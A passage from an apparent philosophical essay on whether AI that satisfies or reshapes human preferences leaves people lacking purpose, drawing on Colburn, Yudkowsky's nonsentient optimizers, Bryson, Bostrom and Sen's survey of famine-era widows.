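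Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) relies instead on how people appraise their own preferences. Agnes's contentment would pass this test if she approves of it, which seems too easy. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she didn't feel that way. Her reluctance seems more her own than her approval of obedience does, because her upbringing produced the approval.

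Colburn allows that even complete openness may not be enough. Suppose an AI tells Agnes exactly why she has no prospects, offers to remove her ambition, and does so with her consent. Nothing is hidden, but she might have refused if the AI had also offered her the money for a shop, so her other options matter too.

It also matters which wish is changed. After Tomas loses his craving for status, he can still decide that he was better off with it and try to get it back. But someone who loses the wish to steer her own life has less reason to object to the next change, or to ask whether the last one was a mistake. People rely on that wish to protect all their others, so they should be most reluctant to weaken it. Wanting to be needed is more like wanting status, and a man whom nobody needs might reasonably choose to care less about being needed, provided he first had a real chance to be useful.

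### An AI that is not a person

Yudkowsky's remaining suggestion would not alter people's minds. *Nonsentient Optimizers* (December 2008) considers an AI that steers events towards its goals without experiencing anything. Natural selection produced the eye without having a mind, but nobody has shown that a superintelligence could work without having experiences.

One of his reasons is that an AI predicting how Marek would react to bad news might simulate him in such detail that the simulation was itself a person, who would suffer and then vanish when the calculation ended. Yudkowsky wanted a test, which he called a *nonperson predicate*, that could show for certain that a computation was not a person. He thought that building an AI that wasn't a person might be easier than finding such a test for everything it computed, but admitted he was still somewhat confused about the subject.

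The other reasons concern the AI's standing. If it were a person, its makers would have to ensure that it had a good life, and might owe it rights. Yudkowsky imagined trillions of conscious AIs who were peaceful, paid their rent, and cared above all about making giant cheesecakes. If these AIs asked for the vote, people would have to oppress them or let them fill the galaxy with cheesecake. If the makers started with an unconscious AI, they could make it conscious later.

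A conscious AI built to enjoy helping people would also be a contented servant. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing such a being would violate its autonomy, while Petersen thinks in *The ethics of robot servitude* that it could be permissible. An AI without experiences would avoid this dispute. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson also recommends machines that are not persons. Her *Robots Should Be Slaves* explains that its title means "servants you own", not people you own.

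People may find it easier to live beside an AI that isn't conscious. A weightlifter doesn't feel humiliated by a forklift truck, and nobody thinks of the truck as the central figure. But it would make Ines and Marek just as redundant as a conscious AI would. Although it couldn't look down on people if it governed them, they would be no more able to overrule it than a conscious AI.

Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, said it mattered a lot to him whether the beings he talked to had experiences. Friends who can feel something would therefore still offer something that an unconscious machine couldn't. Bostrom replied that people who got into the habit of talking to machines might eventually forget about the question. If he is right, this reason for needing one another would fade, even if the machines still had no experiences.

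### Children who don't miss it

Bostrom made a similar point about people who grow up with AI companions. They may think their elders, who insist on spending time with other humans, just have "hang-ups". He found it hard to form an opinion on this that reflected more than his own upbringing.

The elders' dismay is weak evidence that the young have lost something. *31 Laws of Fun* imagines that Benjamin Franklin would be horrified by parts of the present, and says this is because the world has improved since his time. A commenter asked how anyone could know that. Franklin might instead be horrified because parts of the present are bad.

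The contentment of the young is weak evidence too. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a terrible famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Such cases help explain why, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes, many writers refuse to equate well-being with happiness. A doctor could have checked the widows' health by examining them, but no similar examination can show whether a contented child lacks a sense of purpose.

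Suppose you think children raised with a benevolent AI are equally likely to lose something important or to lose nothing. You expect them to be content either way, because they have never known anything else. Say the chance that they are content is 95% if they have lost nothing and 90% if they have lost something. Finding them content should then raise your confidence that they have lost nothing from 50% to only about 51%. People who think a life can go badly only by feeling bad will give the children's contentment far more weight.

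Asking people who have lived both ways would be more informative. Young adults from a valley where the AI does everything could spend five years in one where it does much less, and others could move in the opposite direction. Habit would probably explain the result if nearly all of them wanted to go home, but it could not if most of them preferred the same valley wherever they had grown up. The movers would need enough time to learn what the other valley had to offer, because a girl who can't concentrate on a hard problem for an hour would be a poor judge of Vera's seminar in her first week.
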